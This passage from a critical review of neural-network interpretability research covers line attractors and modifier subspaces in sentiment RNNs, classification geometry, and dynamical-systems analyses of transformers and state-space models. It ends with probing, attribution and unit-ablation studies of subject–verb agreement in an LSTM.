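An analysis of derivatives cannot show that the network depends on these directions when it processes real reviews, so Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed them from the hidden state at every step, using the same kind of projection as in amnesic probing. They removed three directions, which span what they called the modifier subspace. Without this subspace, the network gave nearly the same running scores to "This movie is awesome. I like it." and to versions with "not" or "extremely", but it still added up the ordinary words correctly. Over the whole test set, removing the subspace reduced accuracy about as much as shuffling the words did. Removing three random directions had a negligible effect.

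This is evidence that the modifier subspace is necessary in one GRU on one dataset. It is more specific than most ablation results because the damage matches the mechanism. The network lost its sensitivity to modifiers but kept its ability to add. But the random directions are a weak control, because the hidden state uses only a few of its many dimensions, so three random directions will mostly contain activity that hardly matters. Removing three other directions with as much activity as the modifier subspace would have been a fairer comparison.

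The same directions give extra weight to the first few words of a review, because the network's initial state lies far from the line attractor, on the same side as the intensifiers. Removing the part of the initial state that lies along these directions reduced test accuracy by 0.17 percentage points, or 68 reviews. The last words also count for more, because each word's effect starts out larger than its lasting value and takes about 50 tokens to settle. When the researchers added 50 blank tokens to the end of every review to let these effects settle, test accuracy fell by 0.05 points, or 20 reviews. The extra weight on first and last words seems real, since accuracy dropped by similar amounts on the much larger training set, but it explains very little of the network's accuracy.

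### Rebuilding the mechanism as a bag-of-words model

If the explanation is right, adding modifiers to a bag-of-words model should bring it close to the network's accuracy. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo built a model with the score

$$b + \sum_t \Big( \beta(x_t) + \sum_{p=1}^{3} s_p(t)\, \beta_p(x_t) \Big)$$

The ordinary weight of a word is $\beta(x_t)$. The three extra weights $\beta_p(x_t)$ apply only after a modifier and are scaled by $s_p(t)$, the summed influence of earlier modifiers. A modifier $d$ words back contributes $\alpha e^{-d/\tau}$ to this sum, where the strength $\alpha$ and time constant $\tau$ are learned in training.

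Suppose, in a made-up example with one set of extra weights, that "bad" has an ordinary weight of −3 and an extra weight of 5, and that "not" has a strength of 1 and a time constant of 4. In "not bad", the influence of "not" is $e^{-1/4}$, or 0.78, so "bad" contributes −3 + 3.9 = 0.9. With four words between them, the influence is 0.29 and "bad" contributes about −1.6.

The full model had 400 modifier words and treated the beginning and end of each review specially. The table shows the test accuracy of several versions of the model.

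| Model | Yelp | IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 93.57% | 89.47% |
| With emphasis at the beginning and end | 94.37% | 89.60% |
| With modifier words | 95.40% | 90.68% |
| With both | 95.63% | 90.75% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 89.63% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 91.59% |
| Vanilla network | 92.96% | 89.55% |

On Yelp, the full model closed 2.06 points of the 2.27-point gap between bag-of-words and the GRU, or about 91%. This is good evidence that modifiers with fading effects are enough to get most of the GRU's advantage on this task, and an elaborate understanding of grammar seems unnecessary.

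It is much weaker evidence that the GRU works this way, because the researchers trained the new model separately on the reviews and compared only overall accuracy. The GRU was wrong on 4.16% of the 40,000 test reviews and the new model on 4.37%. With two possible answers, they could have disagreed on as few as 0.21% of the reviews (about 80) if they made almost exactly the same mistakes, or as many as 8.53% (about 3,400) if they made entirely different ones.

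Accuracy measures how well a model does the task, not how closely it copies another model. On IMDb, the GRU beat bag-of-words by only 0.16 points, while the model that supposedly imitates the GRU's mechanism beat bag-of-words by 1.28 points. That model evidently learned something useful about IMDb reviews that the GRU did not, or used it better. On Yelp, it also beat the LSTM, which has its own modifier subspace.

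The idea that words like "not" shift the value of their neighbours could also have come from linguists, who proposed it years before anyone looked for fixed points, or from earlier sentiment classifiers, which used lists of such words. Given how English works, one would therefore expect a model to succeed with modifiers, whatever happens inside a GRU.

A closer test would take the modifier weights from the network instead of learning them from the reviews. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo did part of this. They approximated the input Jacobian after each modifier by

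$$J^{\text{inp}}(h^{\text{mod}}) \approx J^{\text{inp}}(h^*) + \sum_{p=1}^{P} \big((h^{\text{mod}} - h^*)^\top m_p\big) A_p$$

where each $m_p$ is a modifier direction and each $A_p$ a fixed matrix. Two terms captured 96% of the variation between modifiers and three captured 98%. This formula does describe the GRU itself, but only for one step after a modifier, and small errors in a single step can build up over a review, as they did in the linearised LSTM. The removal experiment remains the best evidence that the GRU uses the modifier subspace, since it changed the GRU and not a substitute.

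Vanilla networks don't seem to have this mechanism. Shuffling the words did not reduce the vanilla network's accuracy on Yelp, and the researchers found no clear modifier subspace in it. They suspect that vanilla networks could implement the same mechanism but are too hard to train.

### More than two classes

A line can store only one number, so a network that sorts texts into several classes needs a space with more dimensions. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) found in *The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs* that the shape of this space depends on how the classes relate to each other.

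When each text belongs to exactly one of $N$ unrelated classes, such as sport, business or world news, the fixed points fill a simplex with $N-1$ dimensions. This is a line segment for two classes, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. $N-1$ dimensions are enough because only the differences between the class scores matter. A text with 5, 2 and 1 words of evidence for three classes should get the same label as one with 7, 4 and 3, so the network doesn't have to store the total.

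In a network trained to sort news articles into three classes, the hidden state moved within a roughly equilateral triangle whose corners lined up with the three readout vectors. The word "football" pushed the state towards the corner for sport. Only two modes of the recurrent Jacobian lasted as long as a typical article, and both moved the state within the plane of the triangle. In networks trained on artificial texts with $N$ classes, the state moved in $N-1$ dimensions, for $N$ up to ten.

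Two other kinds of task produced other shapes:

- Star ratings from one to five gave a plane, not the line one might expect from an ordered scale. One dimension roughly tracked whether a word was favourable and the other how intense it was. "Horrible" therefore had a different effect from several uses of "poor", and "okay" counted as evidence for three stars.
- Labels that can occur together gave one dimension per label. With the emotions "admiration" and "approval", the network had to decide on each separately, and the fixed points filled a two-dimensional region. In an artificial version of the task, this was a clear square.

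Aitken and colleagues could predict these shapes without looking at a network. They counted how often each word occurs in each class, arranged the counts in a matrix and found how many dimensions account for most of the variation. Three unrelated classes gave two dimensions, and so did ratings from one to five stars. This supports the view that the networks add up evidence from individual words. But the shape alone is weak evidence about any particular network, because other models that add up word evidence could have it too. The shape also depends on training, where a strong penalty on large weights gave fewer dimensions and a weak penalty could give more.

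### Short commands with too few resting points

The simplex doesn't appear in every classification task. In *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026) trained small recurrent networks to recognise what a voice assistant's user wants from requests such as "Play twenties on Groove Shark". The SNIPS dataset has seven such intents with about 2,000 examples each, so the simplex rule predicts six dimensions. In networks with 20 hidden units, four dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the GRU and vanilla network, and five did in the LSTM. In a regular simplex with seven corners, four dimensions would account for only 67%. The number of dimensions also changed with network size. A prediction based on word counts might also have been lower than six if some intents share much of their vocabulary, but Sanchez-Karhunen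 and colleagues compared their results only with the simple rule.

The fixed points also differed. The search found a few separate stable points instead of a continuous region. It also found saddle points, which attract the state from some directions and repel it in others. One GRU with 16 hidden units had three stable points and four saddle points. Other networks had four or five stable points, and none had seven.

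Yet the final hidden states formed seven clear clusters, one for each intent, and each cluster lined up with the readout vector for its intent. If the search found every stable point, the fixed points cannot explain the answers by themselves, because without further input the GRU's seven clusters would eventually merge into three or fewer. The network answers correctly because it reads out the state as soon as the sentence ends, before the clusters can merge. In a long review, the state spends most of its time close to a fixed point, but a command of five or six words may end before the state settles. The team's conference paper, *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024), left the role of the fixed points to future work, and the 2026 study doesn't include an intervention that would test it.

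Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues also used the geometry to diagnose errors. They trained a GRU on ATIS, a set of questions about air travel, 74% of which have the same intent, asking about a flight. The network was right 93.7% of the time but failed on many rare intents. For each intent, they measured how well its final states separate from those of other intents, on a scale from −1 to 1 where negative values mean that the states lie closer to another group. They also measured how well the readout vector lines up with the centre of the group, where 1 is perfect alignment.

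| Intent | Training examples | Test examples | F1 score | Separation | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 3,666 | 632 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Aircraft | 81 | 9 | 0.71 | −0.13 | 0.91 |
| Flight number | 12 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Meal | 6 | 6 | 0.00 | −0.21 | 0.38 |
| Quantity | 51 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.88 |

Questions about meals fail on both measures. Questions about flight numbers form a distinct group, but their readout vector points in the wrong direction, which suggests that the network distinguishes these questions from others but gives them the wrong label. A researcher could test this explanation directly by changing only the readout vector and checking whether that corrects the errors. For now, the evidence is a correlation based on eight test questions.

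"Quantity" does well on both measures but still has a low F1 score. The network correctly labelled all three quantity questions, but it also gave that label to about five questions with other intents. Neither measure detects these errors, because both are based on where an intent's own sentences end up and leave out sentences with other intents that end up in the same place.

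## Can transformers be explained as dynamical systems?

The sentiment networks were easy to analyse in one respect, because each repeatedly applied the same update to a state of fixed size. Researchers could find the update's fixed points, linearise it around them and test the resulting account by removing directions from the hidden state. It is reasonable to expect similar claims about transformers to identify fixed points, describe their local stability and test a prediction.

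Each layer of a transformer has its own weights, so there is no single update to analyse from layer to layer. A state that one layer leaves unchanged will usually change at the next. Successive layers can also cancel each other's effects. If one layer doubles the first coordinate of a small disturbance and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite, the two together leave the disturbance unchanged, even though each layer alone can double the size of a disturbance. The weights do stay the same from one token to the next, but the state grows because the model draws on every token so far.

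### Depth, training and generation

Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, surveys about 200 papers and separates three sequences along which a language model changes:

| Sequence | State | Update | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | The vectors of all tokens after layer $\ell$ | $x^{\ell+1} = x^{\ell} + f^{\ell}(x^{\ell})$ | New weights at every step, and only about 6 to 100 steps |
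| Training | The weights $\theta$ | $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \nabla L(\theta_t)$ | The data and the step size change |
| Generation | The whole text so far | Draw a token from $\mathrm{softmax}(z/T)$ and append it | The state grows and never returns to an earlier value |

Here $L$ is the training loss, $\eta$ the step size, $z$ the logits and $T$ the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is.

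The survey labels each result as proved, measured or conjectured. The proved results hold for simplified models, and a trained network may behave differently. For instance, one theorem shows that token vectors drift together as depth increases under idealised attention. Farid measured this in GPT-2 on a scale where 1 means that all the vectors point the same way. With random weights, alignment rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the layers, consistent with the theorem. In the trained model, it started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87. One conjecture is that each prompt lies in a "basin" that determines whether the model ends up repeating itself.

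Trained layers also combine rather like the pair of layers that cancel out. Farid measured how much Pythia-70M, a small open model, stretches a disturbance from input to output. He compared this with how much the model would stretch the disturbance if it reached every layer in the direction that layer stretches most. On a logarithmic scale, the ratio of the first amount to the second fell from 0.67 to 0.36 during training. The Jacobian of any one layer is therefore a poor guide to what the whole network does.

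The classical tools of dynamical systems theory suit training best because training repeats one rule many times. Near a minimum of the loss with curvature $\lambda$, each step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1 - \eta\lambda$, so the minimum is stable only if $\eta\lambda$ is less than 2. In 144 runs of a one-block transformer, the largest curvature ended at or just above $2/\eta$, and the loss kept oscillating. This helps explain training, but not how the trained network computes its output, such as which verb to use.

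### Repetition loops

For generation, the clearest case is the repetition loop, in which a model writes the same phrase over and over. When GPT-2 small always took the most likely token, it ended in a loop on 37 of 40 prompts. At a higher temperature it can escape by drawing a different token. If the logit of the repeating token exceeds that of a single competitor by a gap $\Delta$, the chance of escaping at that step is

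$$\frac{e^{-\Delta/T}}{1 + e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

When $\Delta/T$ is large, this is close to $e^{-\Delta/T}$, the same exponential that governs how often noise pushes a particle out of a potential well. Confirming the formula tells us little about GPT-2, because the formula follows directly from the softmax.

The median of the smallest gap in each cycle rose from 0.36 in the second repetition to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. At a temperature of 0.5, with one competitor, these gaps give escape chances of 33%, 0.9% and 0.07%. In most loops the gap then levels off, so the model would eventually escape if it could write forever. Farid summarised each loop's growth in three numbers and used them to predict the temperature at which the model has an even chance of escaping. For lengths of 4 to 256 repetitions, the predictions were typically within 9% to 25% of a full calculation from all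 the logits.

This account explains how long loops last, given how the gap grows, but it doesn't identify the parts of GPT-2 that widen the gap (induction heads are an obvious candidate). A remedy based on the account, raising the temperature whenever a loop began, mostly failed. It cut the share of texts that ended in exact loops from 68% to 6%, but 94% of the texts were still repetitive. Farid attributes this to the repeated phrase remaining in the context, while temperature affects only the drawing of new tokens.

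### Hallucination as an attractor

An attractor is a set of states that nearby states move towards. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) argues that hallucination, in which a model fluently makes false statements, is an attractor that is easy to enter and hard to leave.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 28 layers. Akarlar sampled 20 completions for each of 61 prompts and found 27 that gave at least two correct and two hallucinated answers. For example, the model completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" sometimes with the correct answer, "Naypyidaw", and sometimes with "Yangon". The prompt is the same, so the difference must come from the random choice of tokens. In 23 of the 25 prompts analysed, the model's predictions clearly diverged as soon as the first token was generated.

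For eight of these prompts, Akarlar then patched activations between runs. Copying one layer's hidden state at the newest token from a hallucinated run into a correct one produced a hallucination in 68.5% of trials, averaged over layers. The reverse patch produced a correct answer in 16.0%. The highest rates for any single layer were 87.5% and 33.3%, respectively.

This asymmetry is weak evidence for an attractor because only one direction has a baseline. Without a patch, resampling gave a correct answer 10.4% of the time, but Akarlar doesn't report how often it gave a hallucination. In the full list of samples, the 27 prompts produced hallucinations about 55% of the time with no intervention. The eight patched prompts may do so more often, since they rarely produced correct answers. A fair baseline would continue each correct run from the same point without a patch and count how often it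 still ended in a hallucination.

The rates also vary a lot between experiments that used the same patch, at layer 20 just after the first token, with 24 trials each:

| Experiment | Hallucinated to correct | Correct to hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing layers | 20.8% | 87.5% |
| Comparing steps | 29.2% | 58% to 67% |
| Comparing lengths of patch | 12.5% | 58.3% |
| Comparing controls | 33.3% | not reported |

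Patching four consecutive steps raised the correction rate from 12.5% to 33.3%, and Akarlar concludes from this that correcting a hallucination takes sustained intervention. But in the last row of the table, patching a single step also reached 33.3%. The 87.5% figure is the highest of 28 layers, with no correction for multiple comparisons, and Akarlar calls the best-layer results exploratory.

The study reports no fixed point and no Jacobian. The closest thing to a stability test is a preliminary experiment in which Akarlar removed a direction associated with hallucination, and the model restored it within two or three steps. An attractor would produce this recovery, but so could the text itself, because "Yangon" would still be there and the model could attend to it again. The simpler explanation is that a language model tends to continue consistently with what it has already written, which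 accounts for the early commitment without basins of attraction.

A probe on the hidden state before any token was generated also predicted how often each prompt led to hallucination, with a correlation of 0.776. But the probe had mostly learned to recognise the type of prompt. Among prompts of a single type, the correlation fell to −0.05 for invented names, −0.20 for false premises and 0.45 for factual prompts, and none of the three was statistically significant.

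### Chaos in written reasoning

A deterministic system is chaotic if its states stay within bounds but tiny differences between them grow exponentially:

$$d(t) \approx d(0)\, e^{\lambda t}, \qquad \lambda > 0$$

The rate $\lambda$ is called the Lyapunov exponent. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) looked for this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They added random vectors with a length of about 0.0004 to the prompt's token vectors, had the model always choose the most likely next token, and compared the runs.

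In about 90% of pairs, the two runs began with the same tokens, and during this stretch the distance between their hidden states sometimes shrank. Then one token differed and the texts quickly diverged. Exponential curves fitted this pattern poorly, so Jaca and colleagues could not obtain a robust exponent. They instead counted the tokens before the first difference. In his survey, Farid lists their result as a measurement of diverging generations, but he also writes that nobody has measured the exponent for generation.

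A threshold alone can produce such a jump. If the two highest logits are 10.000 and 9.999, a disturbance of 0.002 can change which token is chosen, and every later prediction then depends on the new token. The study shows that generation is sensitive to tiny disturbances, which matters for anyone who needs a model's output to be reproducible. It doesn't show that these disturbances grow exponentially, which would be needed to call the behavior chaotic.

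Jaca and colleagues made one informative intervention: they allowed each token to attend only to the last $w$ tokens and measured when the runs diverged. With $w = 1$ the runs never diverged, which the architecture guarantees because attention is the only route between positions. With very small windows they diverged almost immediately. With medium windows they stayed identical, apparently because the disturbed prompt left the window before it could change a token. With large windows they diverged again, but later. This supports the claim that attention to the prompt carries the disturbance forward.

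They also computed Jacobians for the parts of each layer. Attention and feedforward blocks could stretch a disturbance at every layer, while normalisation counteracted the growth. A disturbance that passed through the whole model grew in the first layers, levelled off and shrank in the last ones. The researchers found similar results in Phi-4-mini-instruct. Unlike the Jacobians of the sentiment networks, these come from the states the model passed through, not from fixed points, so they don't show where the state would settle. They also don't explain how the model reasons. The example prompts are requests for essays, including one on interstellar propulsion, and the researchers did not measure whether the disturbances made answers better or worse.

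Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, describes the shape of more than 25,000 such trajectories in two Llama models. For legal problems, the number of dimensions that held 95% of the variation fell from 501 in the 8-billion-parameter model to 274 in the 70-billion one. For mathematics it was 501 in both. These results are descriptive and easy to overinterpret. Anderson also reports that successive movements of the hidden state, $h_{t+1} - h_t$ and $h_{t+2} - h_{t+1}$, have an average cosine of about −0.4 in every subject. Unrelated points with the same spread would give about −0.5, because both differences contain $h_{t+1}$ with opposite signs. The negative cosine therefore needs no special mechanism, although Anderson suggests that it arises because attention and feedforward layers pull in opposite directions.

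### Counting characters to break a line

The shape of hidden states can help explain a behaviour if researchers also show how the model uses that shape. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. If a line can hold 40 characters and already has 35, an eight-letter word must go on the next line. The model receives tokens of varying length rather than characters, so it has to compute the character count.

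According to Gurnee and colleagues, the model adds up the lengths of the tokens and represents the total as a position along a curve in a few dimensions of the hidden state. Each sparse feature is active over a range of totals that overlaps with its neighbors' ranges, much as place cells in an animal's brain are active at particular locations. Certain attention heads "twist" the curve, each by a different offset, which lets the model compare the total with the width of the line.

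Researchers tested the account with causal interventions. If the account is right, replacing the model's representation of a 35-character count with that of a 10-character count should make the model act as though the line had plenty of room. They also found character sequences that disrupt the counting.

This explains a behaviour, but the explanation isn't dynamical in the sense that a line attractor is. The GRU's update carries its running total from word to word, whereas a transformer's attention heads compute the count at each position from the tokens before it. The points on the curve represent possible values of the count, but nothing suggests that they are resting points.

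*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* looked for the same structure in other models. It found features that respond most strongly at particular positions in a line, but automatically generated descriptions of them could miss their role in counting. A model's size alone did not determine how well it placed line breaks.

### Models that do repeat an update

State-space models are closer to the sentiment networks because they keep a state of fixed size and update it at every token. In Mamba, a widely studied design, each layer computes

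$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t u_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

where $u_t$ is the layer's input. The complication, as *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) explains, is that the matrices depend on the current token. A token can therefore make the layer keep its state or forget it. Suppose the learned decay factor for one entry is 0.9 and each token raises it to a power of its own. A token with the power 0.01 preserves 99.9% of the entry, and one with the power 5 preserves only 59%. An eigenvalue alone no longer gives a time constant, as it did for the Yelp LSTM.

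*Mamba Modulation* (2025) found some learned factors close to 1 and others close to 0 throughout the 48 layers of a model, which suit long and short memory respectively. It uses the way the state's size changes as the text grows to connect this spectrum to Mamba's failure on texts longer than those it was trained on. This comes closer to explaining a behaviour than a plot of trajectories, because it links a property of the update to a particular failure.

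Probing the state directly can be misleading. In *Lost in State Space* (2026), probes on the raw final state of Mamba-130M always predicted the most common class. But Mamba reads the state through $C_t$, which depends on the token, so a fixed probe's failure doesn't show that the information is missing. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) intervenes on Mamba's activations instead. Its evaluations used texts of 100 to 1,000 tokens, which are too short to show how the model retains information over long documents.

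Depth-recurrent or "looped" transformers apply the same block of layers several times before producing a token, which makes fixed points possible in depth. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) introduced such a model, Huginn, and followed its hidden states over many repetitions. The state settled at a point for some tokens, and circled in an orbit or drifted steadily for others. The same pattern appeared from different random starting states, which is some evidence of stability. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) also found orbits inside the repeated block on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found that one layer could be orbiting while another had settled.

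*Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) points out that an orbit might be a slowly fading disturbance rather than a step-by-step calculation. If a disturbance rotates and shrinks by 5% at each repetition, 21% of it remains after 30 repetitions, and a plot of the path would show several turns around a point that the state is approaching. Removing the circular motion and checking whether the answers change would help distinguish between these possibilities.

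One consequence of fixed points in depth can be tested directly. A looped model computes attention keys and values for every token at each repetition, and storing a separate set for each repetition takes a lot of memory. If the state has nearly stopped changing, the last set should work in place of the others. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) reports that sharing the last set in this way cut accuracy on GSM8K from 50.6% to 21.2% in a model with 1.6 billion parameters whose training did not encourage suitable fixed points. In models whose training did encourage them, sharing reduced the memory to a third at five repetitions, and average performance across tasks stayed within 0.4 points. The fixed points explain why sharing works in some looped models and fails in others, but they don't explain how any of these models solves a mathematics problem.

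## What do the methods find on the same task, subject–verb agreement?

The methods are hard to compare across the studies described so far, which mostly used different networks and tasks. Subject–verb agreement is the best exception, because three groups applied probing, attribution and ablation to the same LSTM in 2018 and 2019. Others have since looked for the source of the same behaviour in transformers.

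### The task and how to score it

Tal Linzen and colleagues made agreement a standard test in 2016. The researcher gives the model the beginning of a sentence and compares the probabilities it assigns to the singular and plural forms of the verb. In "The boys near the car greet", "car" is an attractor, a noun between subject and verb that differs from the subject in number. Accuracy is the share of sentences in which the model assigns the correct form the higher probability.

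The LSTM in question came from Kristina Gulordava and colleagues. It has two layers of 650 units each and learned to predict the next word of Wikipedia text, with no special training on agreement. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, tested it on controlled sentences, 600 for each condition:

| Example | Subject | Noun in between | Accuracy |
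|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the car greets | Singular | Singular | 99.2% |
| The boy near the cars greets | Singular | Plural | 87.2% |
| The boys near the car greet | Plural | Singular | 92.0% |
| The boys near the cars greet | Plural | Plural | 99.0% |

A network that made the verb agree with the nearest noun would get every sentence in the two middle rows wrong. One that used the first noun would get every sentence right, so high accuracy here doesn't prove that the LSTM identifies the subject. Accuracy also doesn't measure how strongly the network prefers the correct verb, since a preference of 51 to 49 counts as much as one of 99 to 1. The transformer studies below measure this margin instead.

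### Probing the LSTM's states

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, trained probes to predict whether the main verb would be singular or plural. They used 1,000 sentences with five words between subject and verb, and trained a separate probe for each of ten parts of the LSTM: the hidden state, the memory cell and the three gates in each of its two layers. In the second layer, probes on the memory cell were right 91% of the time on sentences where the LSTM preferred the right verb, and 65% of the time where it preferred the wrong one. In the first layer, the figures were 76% and 58%.

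These figures are averages over the words of a sentence. To find out how the stored information changes from word to word, the researchers trained one probe per position and tested it at all the others. Probes trained at the subject did poorly on later words, while probes trained on the words between subject and verb worked well on all of those words. The LSTM therefore seems to represent number in one form at the subject and in another on the words after it. A researcher who trained a probe only at the subject might have concluded that the LSTM soon loses the information.

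In sentences where the LSTM went on to choose the wrong verb form, the probes were already less accurate at the subject and the word after it, before any attractor had appeared. After the attractor, their accuracy fell below 50%. Giulianelli and colleagues infer that the state no longer contains number information, but a probe that is reliably worse than chance on two labels is still detecting something, probably the number of the attractor.

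They then used the probes to change the LSTM's behaviour. Just after the subject, they paused the network, compared each probe's prediction with the correct answer and moved the state $h$ a small way in the direction that would reduce the probe's error:

$$h' = h - 0.5\, \nabla_h\, \text{error}(\text{probe}(h),\ \text{correct number})$$

They did this to the hidden state and memory cell of both layers, then let the LSTM continue. For "An official estimate issued in 2003", the original network gave "suggest" a log-probability 0.06 higher than "suggests". After the change, "suggests" was higher by 0.75.

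Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on natural sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense versions of them. The first gain is only about three of 41 sentences, while the second is 18 of 369 and more convincing. The method can't correct errors in practice because it needs the correct answer in advance, but the experiment is more informative than probe accuracy alone. The altered information about grammatical number could still be decoded as later words arrived, even from gates that the researchers had not changed, so the LSTM's own updates carried it forward. But the study reports no comparison with random changes of the same size, and a direction that can influence the verb isn't necessarily one that the LSTM normally uses.

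*Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) gives a clearer example of a model encoding information without using it. The study tested Basque, in which verbs agree with more than their subjects. It found that probes could largely recover the information needed for the right suffix even when the model predicted a wrong one. However, the probes had two hidden layers, so they may have extracted information that was in a form the model's output step could not use.

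### Attribution to words and to constants

Agreement is a convenient test for attribution because grammar determines which word should matter. However, *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method* (2021) notes that attribution methods have sometimes given unexpected patterns on this task. One of these patterns was informative about the LSTM.

Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, split every hidden state of the LSTM into two parts, $h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t$, where $\beta_t$ comes from a chosen source, such as the subject, and $\gamma_t$ from everything else. Where the network applies a nonlinear function to a sum, they use Shapley values to divide the result among the terms. The part of the verb's score that comes from $\beta$ is the chosen source's contribution.

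The source can also be the constants that the LSTM adds inside its gates whatever the input, like $b$ in the update rule of a simple recurrent network. Jumelet and colleagues asked how often the correct verb would win if only one part of the score counted:

| Subject, noun in between | Full score | Subject's part | Constants' part | Subject's part without the constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, singular | 99.2% | 93.0% | 99.8% | 72.7% |
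| Singular, plural | 87.2% | 90.3% | 98.8% | 60.5% |
| Plural, singular | 92.0% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Plural, plural | 99.0% | 100% | 7.0% | 99.8% |

The constants favour the singular almost regardless of the sentence. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that singular is the LSTM's default, and that it predicts a plural verb only when the subject provides evidence for one. This default isn't a simple effect of frequency, because the plural forms of the tested verbs were over five times as common in the training text.

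Neither a probe nor the accuracy figures would have revealed this asymmetry. The asymmetry also shows that attribution scores are easy to misread. "Boy" contributes relatively little to "greets", but replacing it with "boys" usually changes the verb.

The size of the effect depends on where the method places the constants when it divides up a nonlinear function. An earlier version of the analysis always put them first, which gave them more of the credit. In that version, the last column's figure for a singular subject with a plural noun was 14.3%, not 60.5%. Both versions led to the same conclusion about the default.

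*Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) used layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the output score back among the input words. It found that LSTMs did better on agreement when their relevance scores distinguished the subject more clearly from other nouns. This supports the view that LSTMs identify subjects, but a correlation between relevance scores and accuracy doesn't explain how they do it.

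### Ablating 1,300 units one at a time

Lakretz and colleagues looked for the units that store the subject's number. They fixed each of the LSTM's 1,300 units at zero, one at a time, and repeated the agreement tests. Units 776 and 988, both in the second layer, stood out. The table gives accuracy, with a dash where the drop was under 10%.

| Sentence type | Intact | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
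| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| The boy near the car greets | 99.2% | – | – |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2% | 63.7% | – |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2% | – | 54.0% |
| The boys greet | 100% | – | – |

Unit 776 matters only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones, so the researchers call them the plural unit and the singular unit. On Linzen's sentences from real text, removing the plural unit lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, while removing the singular unit had no comparable effect. The researchers needed the controlled sentences to find the singular unit's role. Lakretz and colleagues report that their main findings also held in LSTMs trained from other random starting points.

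This is good evidence that the units are necessary, because each loss is specific to one number and to the harder sentences. It also shows that the singular isn't only a default. If the network chose the singular whenever it lacked evidence for a plural, removing the singular unit should do little harm. Part of the default that Jumelet and colleagues found may act through this unit, or the default alone may be too weak to outweigh a plural noun next to the verb.

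Removing either unit did not impair agreement in "The boys greet", so number must also be stored elsewhere. To find out where, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear probe for the subject's number on all the other units together, using their state at the subject. They then tested it at every later word in sentences where the two nouns differ in number. The probe still worked at the second "the", but around the second noun its AUROC fell to zero, which means its ranking was exactly reversed. The other units now encoded the number of the latest noun. Probes on either number unit stayed accurate throughout.

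The researchers identified ten of these short-range units. Removing all ten reduced performance on the easier sentences significantly more than removing random sets of the same size. They also observed, but did not quantify, that the two long-range units almost always held the right number, even when the network chose the wrong verb. This suggests that errors occur when the short-range units outweigh the long-range ones. It would also explain the probe results on failed sentences, because a probe on the entire state could follow the attractor while the two long-range units still held the subject's number.

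### How the gates store number

Each LSTM unit has a memory cell $C_t$, which it updates by

$$C_t = f_t\, C_{t-1} + i_t\, \tilde{C}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(C_t)$$

The forget gate $f_t$ controls how much of the old value stays, the input gate $i_t$ controls how much of a new value $\tilde{C}_t$ enters, and the output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the cell's value other units receive. All three gates lie between 0 and 1.

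For the plural unit, an idealised run on "The boys near the car" goes as follows:

1. At "boys", the forget gate is 0, which clears the cell. The input gate is 1 and the new value is −1, so the cell becomes −1.
2. At "near", "the" and "car", the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0, so the cell stays at −1. If the input gate opened at "car", a new value of +1 would cancel the stored one.
3. Before the verb, the output gate is 1, and the unit's activation is tanh(−1), or −0.76.

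The unit has negative output weights to plural verbs, so its negative activation raises their scores. With a made-up weight of −2, the score for "greet" would rise by about 1.5. For a singular subject, the input gate stays closed and the cell remains near zero, which explains why ablating the plural unit does so little harm in those sentences. The singular unit works in the same way, with singular and plural swapped.

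Lakretz and colleagues found that the gates and cells closely follow this scheme, except that the input gate doesn't close fully on the word after the subject. They speculate that this helps with compound nouns, where a second noun determines the number.

Nothing about the word "car" itself shows that it isn't the subject, so something else must close the input gate there. The researchers searched for units that track sentence structure. They trained a linear model to predict, from all the hidden units, how many phrases are still open at each word. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the number rises from 1 at "Ten" to 6 at "teachers" and falls back to 2 at "are". They chose the sentences so that this number did not simply grow with a word's position. The model explained 85% of the variation in this number, and a small group of units had unusually large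 weights.

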